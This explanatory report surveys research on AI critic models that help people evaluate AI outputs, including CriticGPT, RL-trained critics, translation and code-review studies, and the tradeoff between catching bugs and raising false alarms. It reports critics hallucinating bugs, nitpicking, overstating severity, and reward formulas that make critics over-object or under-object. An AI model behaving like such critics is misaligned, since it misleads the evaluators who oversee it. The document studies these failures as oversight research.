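Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to another contractor's more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 62.8% of the time on code with natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues give a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1% for the second figure. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide, roughly 58% to 67%, so the preference on natural bugs is unlikely to be due to chance.

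CriticGPT had an advantage on the planted bugs because it had trained on similar ones, although contractors had also tried to choose bugs that a critic would sometimes miss. People had an advantage on the natural bugs because a contractor had already found each of them. CriticGPT's smaller lead on natural bugs is therefore more surprising than its lead on planted ones.

Preference is also an imperfect measure of a critique's quality. Raters didn't know who had written each critique, but they may often have been able to guess. In the training examples with both kinds, the model's critiques averaged about 310 tokens (words or parts of words) and the human ones about 126. McAleese and colleagues warn that style can inflate preference rates. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's, even though CriticGPT's contained far more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

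Critiques of code with planted bugs can be judged more directly, by whether they mention the bug. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. Special training therefore widened the lead over these contractors but was not necessary for it.

McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to find out why people did worse, and offer three explanations, starting with the most important:

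1. Contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model, even though they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique.
2. They sometimes lacked the specialised knowledge the task needed.
3. Some of the planted bugs were simply very hard to find.

This ranking matters for the two hopes about critics. If short reviews were the main problem, a critic could help a lot just by making capable people more thorough. The second explanation fits the more ambitious hope that critics can supply missing expertise, but a contractor who lacks that expertise may also be unable to check the critique, as in the encryption example. The ranking is the researchers' judgement, and they did not test it in an experiment.

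To estimate how much the training helped, OpenAI trained critics of several sizes and measured how often they missed planted bugs. Larger models missed fewer. By extending the trend for ordinary ChatGPT training, McAleese and colleagues estimated that matching CriticGPT without search would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute, the computation used in the first and largest stage of training. They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, where CriticGPT's training helped most.

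Two results for CriticGPT round to 63% and are easy to confuse. OpenAI's blog post reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on natural bugs, which the paper gives as 62.7%. The 63% in the paper's abstract comes from the comparison with people and is rounded from 62.8%.

These results date from 2024, so current models would probably beat the same contractors by a wider margin, but we can't infer from that how they would compare with specialists.

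### Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

Training CriticGPT required people to plant bugs and rank critiques for months. Much later work avoids this labor by having another model use the critique to revise its answer, then rewarding the critic if the revision is good. *RL4F* (2023) used this idea before CriticGPT. It trained a critic on example critiques, then used PPO to reward it for critiques that improved the output of a second model, which stayed fixed.

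Programming suits this approach because tests can score the revision automatically. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, gave their critic a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. PPO proved unstable, because it relies on an extra network to estimate how good each critique is, and those estimates were noisy. They switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several critiques of the same answer and compares their rewards:

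advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four critiques leads to a passing program, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful critique gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the successful one more likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero, so that answer provides no training signal.

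The critic was based on Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 32 billion parameters. On a set of competition problems, that model solved 7.9% without critiques and 8.4% after revising in response to its own. With critiques from the trained critic, it solved 11.8% after one revision and 16.2% after five. The same critic raised the stronger GPT-4o from 20.6% to 25.5% after five revisions. On a second set of problems, however, one critique from the original Qwen model raised GPT-4o's score to 35.4%, while one from the trained critic raised it only to 33.4%.

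A reward for good revisions can also teach a critic bad habits. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics for mathematics and found that some reward formulas made them too cautious and others too aggressive. A made-up case shows why. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the critic endorses it, the answering model leaves it alone. If the critic objects, the model fixes a wrong answer 30% of the time and keeps a right answer right 60% of the time. Here are the average rewards under two formulas that the study tested:

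| Reward formula | Endorse | Object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The first formula favours endorsing the answer and the second favours objecting, although the critic has the same information in both cases. In the experiments, critics trained with formulas like the first made the answering model less likely to change its answers, so many mistakes remained. Critics trained with the second led the model to correct more mistakes, but also to replace more correct answers with wrong ones.

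Xi and colleagues split the training into two stages. The first rewards the critic only for correctly judging whether an answer is right, which is easy to check when the problem has a known solution. The second adds a reward for good revisions and keeps a smaller reward for correct judgements. With a seven-billion-parameter model on a standard mathematics test, accuracy was 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by Xie and colleagues' method and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic judged answers correctly 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the other critic. This improvement in judgement may matter more to a human evaluator, because somebody has to check the critic's objections to right answers.

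Many tasks have no tests or known solutions. For these, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used another model as a judge. The answering model wrote five revisions for each critique, and the judge compared each revision with the original answer twice, swapping their order to reduce bias. The critic's reward was the share of comparisons that the revisions won, with ties counting as half. This reward still depends on the judge model's preferences, and a revision can improve for reasons unrelated to the critique.

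*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) addresses the second weakness. The critic earns a reward only when its critique identifies a valid problem, the answering model follows the critique, and the revision improves as intended. On creative writing and research tasks, an eight-billion-parameter critic trained this way outperformed an untrained critic based on the much larger gpt-oss-120B.

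Critics can also learn from outcomes that take longer to check. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a critic to assess ideas for machine-learning experiments before anyone ran them. The critic first imitated about 11,000 critiques by Google's Gemini, then trained with GRPO on 15,500 ideas with known experimental results. Its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 66.7%, compared with 54.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without special training, but it was still wrong about a third of the time.

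### Which later critics people have tested

Xie et al. and Xi et al. both present their results as relevant to scalable oversight, but their main experiments involve no human evaluators. They measure whether a model improves its answers and whether the critic judges those answers correctly. A critique can be useful to a model without helping a human evaluator. When Xie et al. prepared their first training examples, they encouraged the critic to recommend starting from scratch if a program failed completely. That may be good advice for a model that can write a new program in seconds, but it gives an evaluator no specific flaw to check.

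Yu and colleagues did involve people. Human evaluators compared critiques of 200 answers, and separately compared the revisions that resulted. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that their critic won and lost, with ties making up the rest:

| Compared with | Critiques: won / lost | Revisions: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 48.0 / 17.0 | 49.0 / 26.5 |
| The same model trained on an AI judge's preferences between critiques | 38.0 / 29.5 | 47.5 / 27.0 |
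| A larger model, Llama 3 70B | 66.0 / 15.5 | 43.0 / 23.5 |

People preferred the new critic's output in every comparison. Its lead over the larger model was very large for critiques but much smaller for revisions, while its lead over the model trained on an AI judge's preferences was larger for revisions than for critiques. So the critiques people prefer don't always lead a model to the best revisions. Because the evaluators were judging the critiques themselves, the study doesn't show whether reading a critique helped anyone judge an answer.

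OpenAI's later code reviewer, trained as part of GPT-5-Codex, has had more exposure to human users than the other critics discussed here. Trębacz and colleagues had people rate its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Its comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant than those of GPT-5 with a default prompt and access only to the changed lines. The reviewer had both dedicated training and more context, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. But Trębacz and colleagues also report that dedicated training improved results beyond what access to the whole repository and the ability to run code had achieved.

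In everyday use at OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were worth acting on, but no comparison group worked without the reviewer, and a programmer may accept a harmless suggestion just to finish the review. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one model both to score code during training and to review it for people. During training, they want the model to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate false alarms, but programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. No study of these later critics appears to have measured whether they help people reach more accurate verdicts.

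## Flaws found with and without a critic

Evaluators can only act on flaws they know about, so both OpenAI studies compared the flaws people found alone with those they found when they could see a critic's comments. Saunders and colleagues began by asking people to choose the better of two answers, but that task was harder to work with. They switched to asking for lists of flaws because they expected an effect to be easiest to measure that way.

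### Eight suggested comments on a summary

Contractors in the 2022 experiment had to list as many different flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone. Others also saw up to eight comments from the critic, each generated with a different setting for how much the wording could vary. The software removed duplicates, ranked the comments by helpfulness score and displayed the scores. A "use" button copied a comment into the contractor's list, where they could edit it.

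Each question had three summaries. The critic wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one honest and one deliberately flawed. Contractors judged each kind of summary with and without the critic, making six conditions, and six people who had not seen the passage before took one condition each. They had no time limit, and OpenAI told them to spend long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. They also rated the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect, and labelled every flaw by severity and type.

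Saunders and colleagues chose long passages to get a larger effect. The longest had 3,840 tokens, or nearly 3,000 words, and the instructions were to read only as much as the task required. People took up to about ten minutes, so those with the longest passages probably skimmed. The experiment is therefore most informative about how a critic affects the work of someone who has not read everything closely.

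An appendix sample from a separate test of the same critic contains eight comments on a summary about measures against the coronavirus in Los Angeles. The comment with the highest score, 0.892, called the summary's last sentence, about hate crimes, irrelevant. The next, at 0.779, pointed out that the article doesn't claim the city was using a navy hospital ship to move people away from virus hotspots. A reader could confirm that error by looking up the ship in the passage. Three more comments made nearly the same objection, that the summary included unnecessary information. The contractor who labelled the comments rejected two of the eight, including one that called something inaccurate without identifying it.

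With the critic's help, contractors listed about 50% more flaws, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. Most of the listed flaws came from the critic, and contractors edited only 15.3% of the critic's comments they used. The critic supplied about as many of these flaws as people found unaided. So for every ten flaws people found unaided, contractors with the critic listed roughly fifteen, ten from the critic and five of their own. That is five fewer of their own than without help. They may have noticed some of those five but found them already written among the critic's suggestions. They may also have searched less, and the counts can't separate these explanations.

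The largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions of relevant information. Contractors also found more major and critical flaws, and somewhat more factual errors. With the critic, they listed at least one flaw in the model's own summaries 78% of the time, up from 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Nobody checked the extra flaws independently, so the ratings could have fallen because contractors judged the summaries more accurately or because they accepted misleading criticisms.

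### Flaws that the writer had hidden

The contractors who wrote the deliberately misleading summaries had recorded the flaw they hid, usually one per summary, so they could check which other contractors had listed it. They also judged whether the other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
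| Valid and novel criticisms per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The last row is calculated from the others. Without the critic, the 0.62 valid criticisms per summary were 73% of the total, so the total was 0.62 / 0.73 = 0.85, of which 0.23 were invalid. With the critic, the total was 0.96 / 0.71 = 1.35, of which 0.39 were invalid. The valid share barely changed, but the lists were longer, so each summary received about 70% more invalid criticisms. Roughly one in three of the additional criticisms was invalid.

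Saunders and colleagues report an error of 5 percentage points (one standard deviation) for each of the two detection rates. If the errors are independent, the 18-point gap between the rates is about two and a half times its own error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. They put the improvement at 50% in their introduction, but a rise from 27% to 45% is an increase of two-thirds. The gap in valid and novel criticisms is smaller than its error and could easily be noise. Even with the critic's comments, people missed the hidden flaw more than half the time.

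The writers judging the lists knew the passage well, but may have been reluctant to accept criticisms of the parts they had written in good faith. Such reluctance would have affected both groups' lists, so it matters more for the absolute numbers than for the comparison between groups.

### Four comments or eight

Earlier in the project, OpenAI had varied the number of comments that contractors saw:

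| Comments shown | Minutes per task | Flaws listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 |

The times have errors of about 0.3 minutes, so the apparent time saving with four comments may be due to chance. The first four comments added 0.32 flaws to the average list and the next four added 0.25, a modest drop. These counts include every flaw contractors listed, with no separate check on validity, so a larger share of the flaws added by the second four comments could be mistakes. In the main experiment, contractors took slightly longer with the critic, but only because they listed more flaws. Each additional flaw was associated with about one more minute.

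OpenAI also tried adding quotations from the passage or summary to support each comment, with buttons that jumped to the right place. This saved a little under a minute but had no effect on the number of flaws people listed. Highlighting the text shared by the comment and the passage saved almost as much time. For these short tasks, locating the evidence does not seem to have limited how many flaws people found.

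The critic learned from critiques written by the same pool of contractors who later used it. Saunders and colleagues describe the result as using models to help their labelers be more careful. That fits the more modest of the two hopes for critics. A contractor who skimmed a passage got comments like those a colleague might have written after reading it properly. The experiment provides much less evidence about flaws that nobody in the pool could have found.

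### Starting from the critic's draft

McAleese and colleagues tested people working with a critic model on code with naturally occurring bugs. In the assisted condition, the form opened with CriticGPT's critique already filled in, and the contractor could delete, edit or add comments. Other contractors then rated the finished critiques, using a description of the known bug as a reference.

Contractors often kept the critic's comments unchanged and often deleted some, but they less often reworded comments or added their own. Raters preferred the resulting critiques to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 65%, so the preference is moderate but unlikely to be due to chance.

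Raters preferred critiques from CriticGPT alone to those from unaided contractors in 62.8% of comparisons on the same kind of code. Having a programmer spend 50 minutes working with CriticGPT did not raise that rate. This comparison is indirect and the intervals overlap, so it doesn't show whether raters would prefer CriticGPT's critiques or the programmer's if they compared the two directly.

These human–critic teams wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The design of the form may partly explain this. In 2022 a critic's comment counted only if the contractor clicked to include it, whereas in 2024 it counted unless the contractor deleted it. Someone who submitted the 2024 draft without reading it would have matched the critic's comprehensiveness exactly. The teams' lead over unaided people is therefore mainly evidence that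 the critic's drafts were good.

Teams of contractors and CriticGPT reported fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone, though more than unaided people. OpenAI could reduce the critic's false claims by making its critiques shorter, but then the critic reported fewer real problems. McAleese and colleagues found that teams achieved a better balance between catching real problems and avoiding false claims than the critic alone did at any length setting. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and seldom added any, so their main contribution was to filter its output.

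The experiment doesn't show why the contractors added so little to the critic's draft. The draft may already have covered every severe problem they could have found, and it may also have discouraged them from searching because it looked finished. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have needed contractors to write their own reviews before seeing the critic's.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

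A critic can also help decide which answers to review again. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without its search procedure, on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT had trained on code. When the critique identified a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

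The 6% and 24% figures come from different groups of answers, so they don't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding errors. The 6% is for "flawless" answers in general, while the 24% is for only those in which the critic claimed to have found a problem. If the critic detects errors better than chance, those answers contain more errors than average, whoever reviews them.

Suppose that second reviewers without a critic would downgrade 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, or 6%. Suppose also that the critic flags 250 of the 1,000, including all 60. If reviewers then looked only at the flagged answers, without seeing any critiques, they would downgrade 60 of 250, or 24%. The increase would come entirely from choosing which answers to review.

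But if the critic named a problem in nearly every answer, there was little sorting, and reading the critiques would have to account for most of the difference. The paper's account of the exercise doesn't give the number of answers the critic flagged. Reading a critique can raise the figure by alerting the reviewer to a real error or by persuading them of a false one. A fairer control group would have reviewed the same flagged answers without the critiques.

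The result is still useful for cleaning up training data. In the example, reviewers would find the same 60 bad answers with a quarter of the work. McAleese and colleagues also used their reward model to put the highest-scoring critiques first, which made reviewers more likely to find a problem and reduced hallucinated bugs. But flaws in answers that the critic did not flag would stay in the data.

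*Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human judgements about AI critiques, also has this limitation. People reviewed an AI agent's attempt at a task only if a judge model had flagged at least one error in it. This was meant to save effort, because reviewing an unflagged attempt would mean doing the whole evaluation from scratch. The data can show how often the flagged errors are real, but not how many errors the judge models missed across all the attempts.

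### Translators who start from an AI's list of errors

CriticGPT is more than two years old, but few experiments have counted the flaws people find when working with newer critics. The most detailed later evidence on text comes from Google, though its critics were no newer than CriticGPT. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked 18 professional translators to mark errors in machine translations of news, eight for Chinese-to-English and ten for English-to-German. A translator marks the faulty words, labels the type of error and rates it as major or minor.

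Three translators first marked each document from scratch. Later they received it again with a list of errors already in place and could delete, change or add to them. The list could be the translator's own, another translator's, or one from an AI system based on GPT-4 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. Nobody told them where it came from. The table gives the changes as percentages of the errors on the starting list:

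| Language pair and starting list | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, own | 10.9 | 7.8 | 81.3 | 30.1 |
| Chinese–English, another translator's | 25.3 | 12.8 | 61.9 | 59.2 |
| Chinese–English, AI | 28.7 | 23.3 | 48.0 | 173.8 |
| English–German, own | 10.2 | 6.4 | 83.4 | 41.0 |
| English–German, another translator's | 20.9 | 11.7 | 67.3 | 54.6 |
| English–German, AI | 24.9 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 202.1 |

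Besides filtering the AI's list, these translators added roughly two errors for every one the AI had marked. The programmers had mostly just filtered CriticGPT's draft. The translators had many errors left to find, since people working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many as the AI systems did.

That ratio allows a rough calculation of whether the AI's list led people to more errors. If the AI marks 100 errors, translators working from scratch would mark about 270. In Chinese–English, translators who start from the AI's list delete 29 of the 100 and add 174, which leaves 245. In English–German they end up with 277. Both totals are close to the 270 they would have marked without the AI. If translators revise their own 270 errors instead, they finish with about 320 in Chinese–English and 350 in English–German. These figures are approximate because the percentages in the table are averages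 across translators, but translators seem to have found more errors by rechecking their own work than by starting from the AI's list.

The AI's list may still have made the results more accurate. No definitive list of translation errors exists, so Riley and colleagues used the revised human lists as a stand-in and measured how closely other lists agreed with them. Starting from an AI's list improved agreement in both language pairs and on both measures, apart from one tie. It also took 12% less time than starting from nothing in Chinese–English and 2% less in English–German, whereas a second human review requires a second round of work.

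Professional translators disagree a great deal about what counts as an error, which makes it hard to say how many real errors any of them missed. On a scale where 1 means that two people marked exactly the same characters with the same severity, pairs of Chinese–English translators working from scratch scored between 0.31 and 0.32. The score rose to between 0.36 and 0.37 when both translators' lists of errors had been revised.

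Riley and colleagues also tested whether translators would accept false errors. For one document in each language pair, they added random one- or two-token errors, all marked as major, to a human's list of errors. On average, translators left 12.8% of the false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few translators accounted for much of this, including one who kept 78.8%, so a group average can hide evaluators who accept most false errors.

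### Newer critics and what people would have missed

For code, the nearest later test is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review. With the AI's review, they found more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at a Swedish software company, compared two ways of offering AI help. Developers mostly preferred to get the AI's review upfront, but that preference doesn't measure how many bugs they found.

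Critics have improved a great deal since then. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on papers with 100 planted errors, and the general-purpose models together caught 91. The test in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is more informative about what critics could add to human review. AI agents reviewed code changes from the history of open-source projects that contained real bugs. Human reviewers had caught some of these bugs before the change went into the project, and developers discovered the others only later.

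In its top five comments, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that had escaped the project's normal review. The second figure matters more here, because it means the agent's comments would have shown reviewers nearly two-thirds of the bugs they missed. The agent also missed about a fifth of the bugs that reviewers caught, so each could in principle catch some bugs that the other misses. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on private company code, where finding a bug more often depends on knowing the wider project.

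Yang and colleagues measured only the potential of the agent's comments to help reviewers, since no reviewer read them. A reviewer would still have to recognise the real bug among five suggestions, and the developers in the 2024 study had more to read but didn't find more severe bugs. Better critics might change that result, but finding out would require a new experiment with people.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports comments from scientists who assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One said they were impressed that the AI had examined a paper's code, which they did not regularly do because it took too long. Another thought the AI's criticism was correct but could not be certain because they had not read all of the code.

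A planned trial would address several of the problems with the earlier experiments. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a preregistered pilot study with 50 students from one laboratory. Each student will first submit an independent review that they can't change later. Some will then receive AI feedback, while the rest keep working alone for the same length of time. The first reviews will show what each student could find unaided, and the control group will show how much improvement comes from a second look alone.

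## Invented bugs and trivial complaints

A critic mixes useful comments with ones that are false or don't matter, and the evaluator has to sort them before reaching a verdict. Whether the critic helps depends on how many bad comments it writes and how often people believe them.

### What makes a comment bad

A critique can contain hallucinated bugs (reported flaws that the answer does not have), nitpicks (true but unimportant complaints), and comments that exaggerate the severity of a real flaw. Hallucinated bugs are the most dangerous because they can lead an evaluator to reject a sound answer. Nitpicks mainly take up an evaluator's attention, but they can also mislead one who counts complaints instead of weighing them.

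CriticGPT's lesser comments on the "/safedir" function show how these problems can occur together. One comment complains that the function opens files only for reading, which is a nitpick. The same comment includes a warning that opening files "without a specific mode" could create vulnerabilities. The code does specify a mode, `"r"`, so the warning is false if it is meant to describe this program. Another warning, about error messages, could matter if strangers can see the program's output, but it is less serious than a flaw that lets them open forbidden files. The critique ends with "these issues must be addressed", as if they were all equally urgent.

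McAleese and colleagues published a similarly mixed CriticGPT critique of a program that encrypts and decrypts text. One comment was that the program has no error handling for input that isn't text, which is a nitpick because the task specified string input. Another was that the decrypted message comes back as bytes. That is correct and matters more, since anyone who encrypts "hello" and decrypts the result gets `b"hello"`, which Python treats as a different kind of value. The critique again ended by presenting both comments as things that need fixing.

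OpenAI's rating form had no question about overstated severity, so the 2024 results don't measure it. For nitpicks and for hallucinated bugs, raters recorded only whether a critique contained at least one, which counts against long critiques. If every comment independently had a 10% chance of being invented, 19% of critiques with two comments would contain a hallucinated bug, compared with 52% of critiques with seven.

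### Who made the most false claims in 2024

On code with naturally occurring bugs, ChatGPT's critiques contained the most hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, followed by critiques from CriticGPT, people working with CriticGPT, and people working alone. Training substantially reduced CriticGPT's false claims, but McAleese and colleagues still called the absolute rate of these claims "quite high".

Part of this ordering may reflect length, because contractors wrote much shorter critiques than the models did. The rates also depend on how well raters could recognise false claims. Raters had a description of the known bug, but no information on whether the critique's other claims were true. A rater who didn't know how a Python library is packaged could easily have accepted the false comment about `Cryptodome`, which would make the count of hallucinated bugs too low.

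Every program in OpenAI's two test sets contained a known bug, so the test sets can't measure how often an invented bug would lead an evaluator to judge a correct program broken. An evaluator who believes an invented bug in a program that has a real one may still correctly conclude that the program is broken.

### Why longer critiques catch more and invent more

Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a bug. They considered this unsurprising, because a longer list is more likely to include any particular flaw, as well as a nitpick. A critic that reports only its highest-confidence claims leaves out less certain ones, some of which are correct. Asking for more comments adds these along with incorrect ones.

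Models that hallucinated bugs more often were also more likely to catch both planted and natural bugs. Removing false claims therefore tends to remove some true ones too, unless the critic gets better at telling them apart.

OpenAI's search procedure, called Force Sampling Beam Search, gave it a way to adjust this balance without retraining the critic. It relies on the format of the critiques, in which each comment follows a highlight, a passage quoted from the answer. The search works as follows:

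1. The software adds the marker that opens a highlight, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software removes the end-of-text signal from both, along with any closing paragraph that has no highlight. It then adds another opening marker, so the critic has to find something more to say. The critic writes four continuations of each.
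4. The scoring, selecting and extending repeat until there have been four rounds in total.
5. From all the critiques written in any round, the software picks the one with the highest value of:

reward model score + length weight × number of highlights

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28 candidates. Short critiques from early rounds remain candidates, so the search can still select one of them.

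Here is an invented example with three of the candidates. The last three columns give the final value under different length weights:

| Critique | Highlights | Reward model score | Weight 0 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | **2.0** | 3.2 |
| C | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | **3.4** |

With no length weight, the search picks A, the short critique with the highest reward model score. With a weight of 0.2 it picks B, and with 0.5 it picks C, even though C has the lowest reward model score. If C's extra comments are mostly guesses, the higher weight yields a few more real bugs but also more invented ones.

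OpenAI tried four weights, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five highlights. It used the setting that averaged four highlights for its main results. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but never highly precise, so it didn't make up for the training that ChatGPT lacked.

The search never tests whether a claim is true. The reward model only predicts how highly contractors would rate a critique. Contractors were told to favour accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks, so the model's scores should penalise false claims that contractors usually notice, but they give much less protection against those that contractors usually believe.

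McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for RLHF. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive.

### When false alarms outweigh the bugs found

The best balance also depends on how many answers have serious flaws. In a hypothetical example, a critic reviews 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain a serious bug. It flags 80 of those 100 but also reports a serious bug in 270 of the other 900. It has caught 80% of the bugs, but only 80 of its 350 flags, or 23%, are right.

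Suppose the evaluators accept 90% of the true flags and find no bugs that the critic missed. They then catch 72 bugs and miss 28. The number of sound answers they fault depends on how well they recognise false flags. If they accept 20% of the false flags, they fault 54 sound answers, and if they accept 5%, they fault 13.5 on average. An evaluator without the critic finds 50 of the bugs and wrongly faults 18 sound answers.

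| | Without the critic | With the critic, accepting 20% of false flags | With the critic, accepting 5% of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 50 | 28 | 28 |
| Sound answers faulted | 18 | 54 | 13.5 |
| Total errors | 68 | 82 | 41.5 |

The same critic raises the number of errors by about a fifth for the less careful evaluators and cuts it by well over a third for the more careful ones. It has no net effect on the number of errors when evaluators accept 14.8% of its false flags. In Riley and colleagues' experiment, translators kept less than this share of false errors for one language pair and more for the other, so both outcomes seem realistic. However, those false errors were random, and a critic's false claims are often more convincing than random ones.

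Changing the share of flawed answers can reverse the result. If 500 of the 1,000 answers had a serious bug and all other rates stayed the same, even the less careful evaluators would make 170 errors with the critic, compared with 260 without it, because there would be more bugs for the critic to find and fewer sound answers for it to wrongly flag. A critic that does well on a test set full of bugs can therefore still do harm when most answers are sound.

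A simple count of errors also treats a missed bug and a wrongly faulted answer as equally bad. In the original example, the less careful evaluators miss 22 fewer bugs with the critic but fault 36 more sound answers. The critic is still worth using if a missed bug is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false accusation. That is plausible for a security hole in a bank's software, but less plausible for a slightly clumsy summary.

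### False alarms from later critics

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared human reviewers' comments with ChatGPT's on the same changes to open-source projects. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, which was already an old model when the study appeared. Human reviewers had made 447 suggestions for improving the code, and ChatGPT made 1,290 comments. Only 45 of the human suggestions (10%) matched a ChatGPT comment. The share rises to 23% if one includes ChatGPT comments that raised the same issue vaguely or proposed a different fix.

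A comment that no human made could be noise or could be something the humans missed, so Crupi and colleagues inspected 292 of ChatGPT's unmatched comments. They felt able to judge 269:

| Judgement | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 43% |
| Not meaningful | 68 | 25% |
| Generic | 86 | 32% |

One of the meaningful comments pointed out a copying mistake that the human reviewers had missed. The program was supposed to shorten two lists of web domains if they got too long, but it stored the shortened second list under the name of the first. In a hallucinated comment, ChatGPT called a new marker on a piece of code redundant, wrongly claiming that a method the code used already had the same marker.

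The generic comments were mostly requests to double-check a change or consider making others. They give an evaluator nothing to confirm or reject because they contain no claim that anything is wrong, so they are not exactly hallucinated bugs or nitpicks. A critic that wrote only such comments would avoid false claims but be useless to the evaluator.

ChatGPT saw one changed file at a time, which could have hidden some problems. But when Crupi and colleagues supplied all the changed files, it matched even fewer of the human comments. The researchers were not developers on these projects and counted a comment as meaningful if it deserved consideration, so the 43% figure doesn't measure how many comments would have improved the program.

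More recent models still raise many false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested several of them as auditors, which read a program and decide whether to block it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and tests hidden from both it and the auditors determined which were defective. Every defective program had already passed visible tests, so the bugs were harder to find than average. Dong also tested auditors on code for scientific problems.

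An auditor could label each finding as a "blocker" or as advice. Each auditor read a program several times, and the main results count a program as flagged if any reading produced a blocker. The table also includes a looser rule that counts advice:

| Code, auditor and rule | Defective programs flagged (%) | Correct programs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short functions, GPT-5.6 Terra, blockers only | 30.0 | 16.0 |
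| Short functions, GPT-5.6 Terra, any finding | 34.5 | 19.3 |
| Short functions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, blockers only | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Short functions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, any finding | 59.1 | 34.0 |
| Short functions, GPT-6 Astra, blockers only | 32.7 | 10.7 |
| Scientific code, GPT-5.6 Terra, asked about the whole problem | 87.7 | 68.7 |
| Scientific code, GPT-5.6 Terra, asked about one step | 72.8 | 36.0 |

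GPT-6 Astra read each program four times and the others read it eight times. The first row's 95% intervals are wide, at 20.0% to 40.7% for defective programs and 10.1% to 22.3% for correct ones. The most important result is that the same critic's performance depends heavily on which findings count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks almost useless if only blockers count, but it flags more defective short functions than any other critic if all findings count. In many of these programs, it reported something but graded it as advice. Critics therefore need to judge severity well, because evaluators who count only blockers can miss a bug that the critic grades as advice.

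Some false alarms on the scientific code had a different source. Each program solved one step of a larger problem, but the original instructions began with the whole problem, and some objections to correct code were that it didn't solve all of it. New instructions that asked about only a single step nearly halved the false alarms, but fewer real bugs were caught. Dong concludes that a recall figure means little without the accompanying false-positive rate.

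The base-rate problem also appears in these data. Of the functions that passed the visible tests, 110 were defective and 910 were correct. At the rates in the first row, GPT-5.6 Terra would raise 33 true alarms and about 146 false ones across these functions, so fewer than one alarm in five would be right.

Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct. In a related experiment on reports of scientific results, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 reports that Dong had built to be free of errors. Eight of those flags identified real mistakes Dong had made, and four were wrong. A critic's false-positive rate can therefore partly reflect mistakes in the test.

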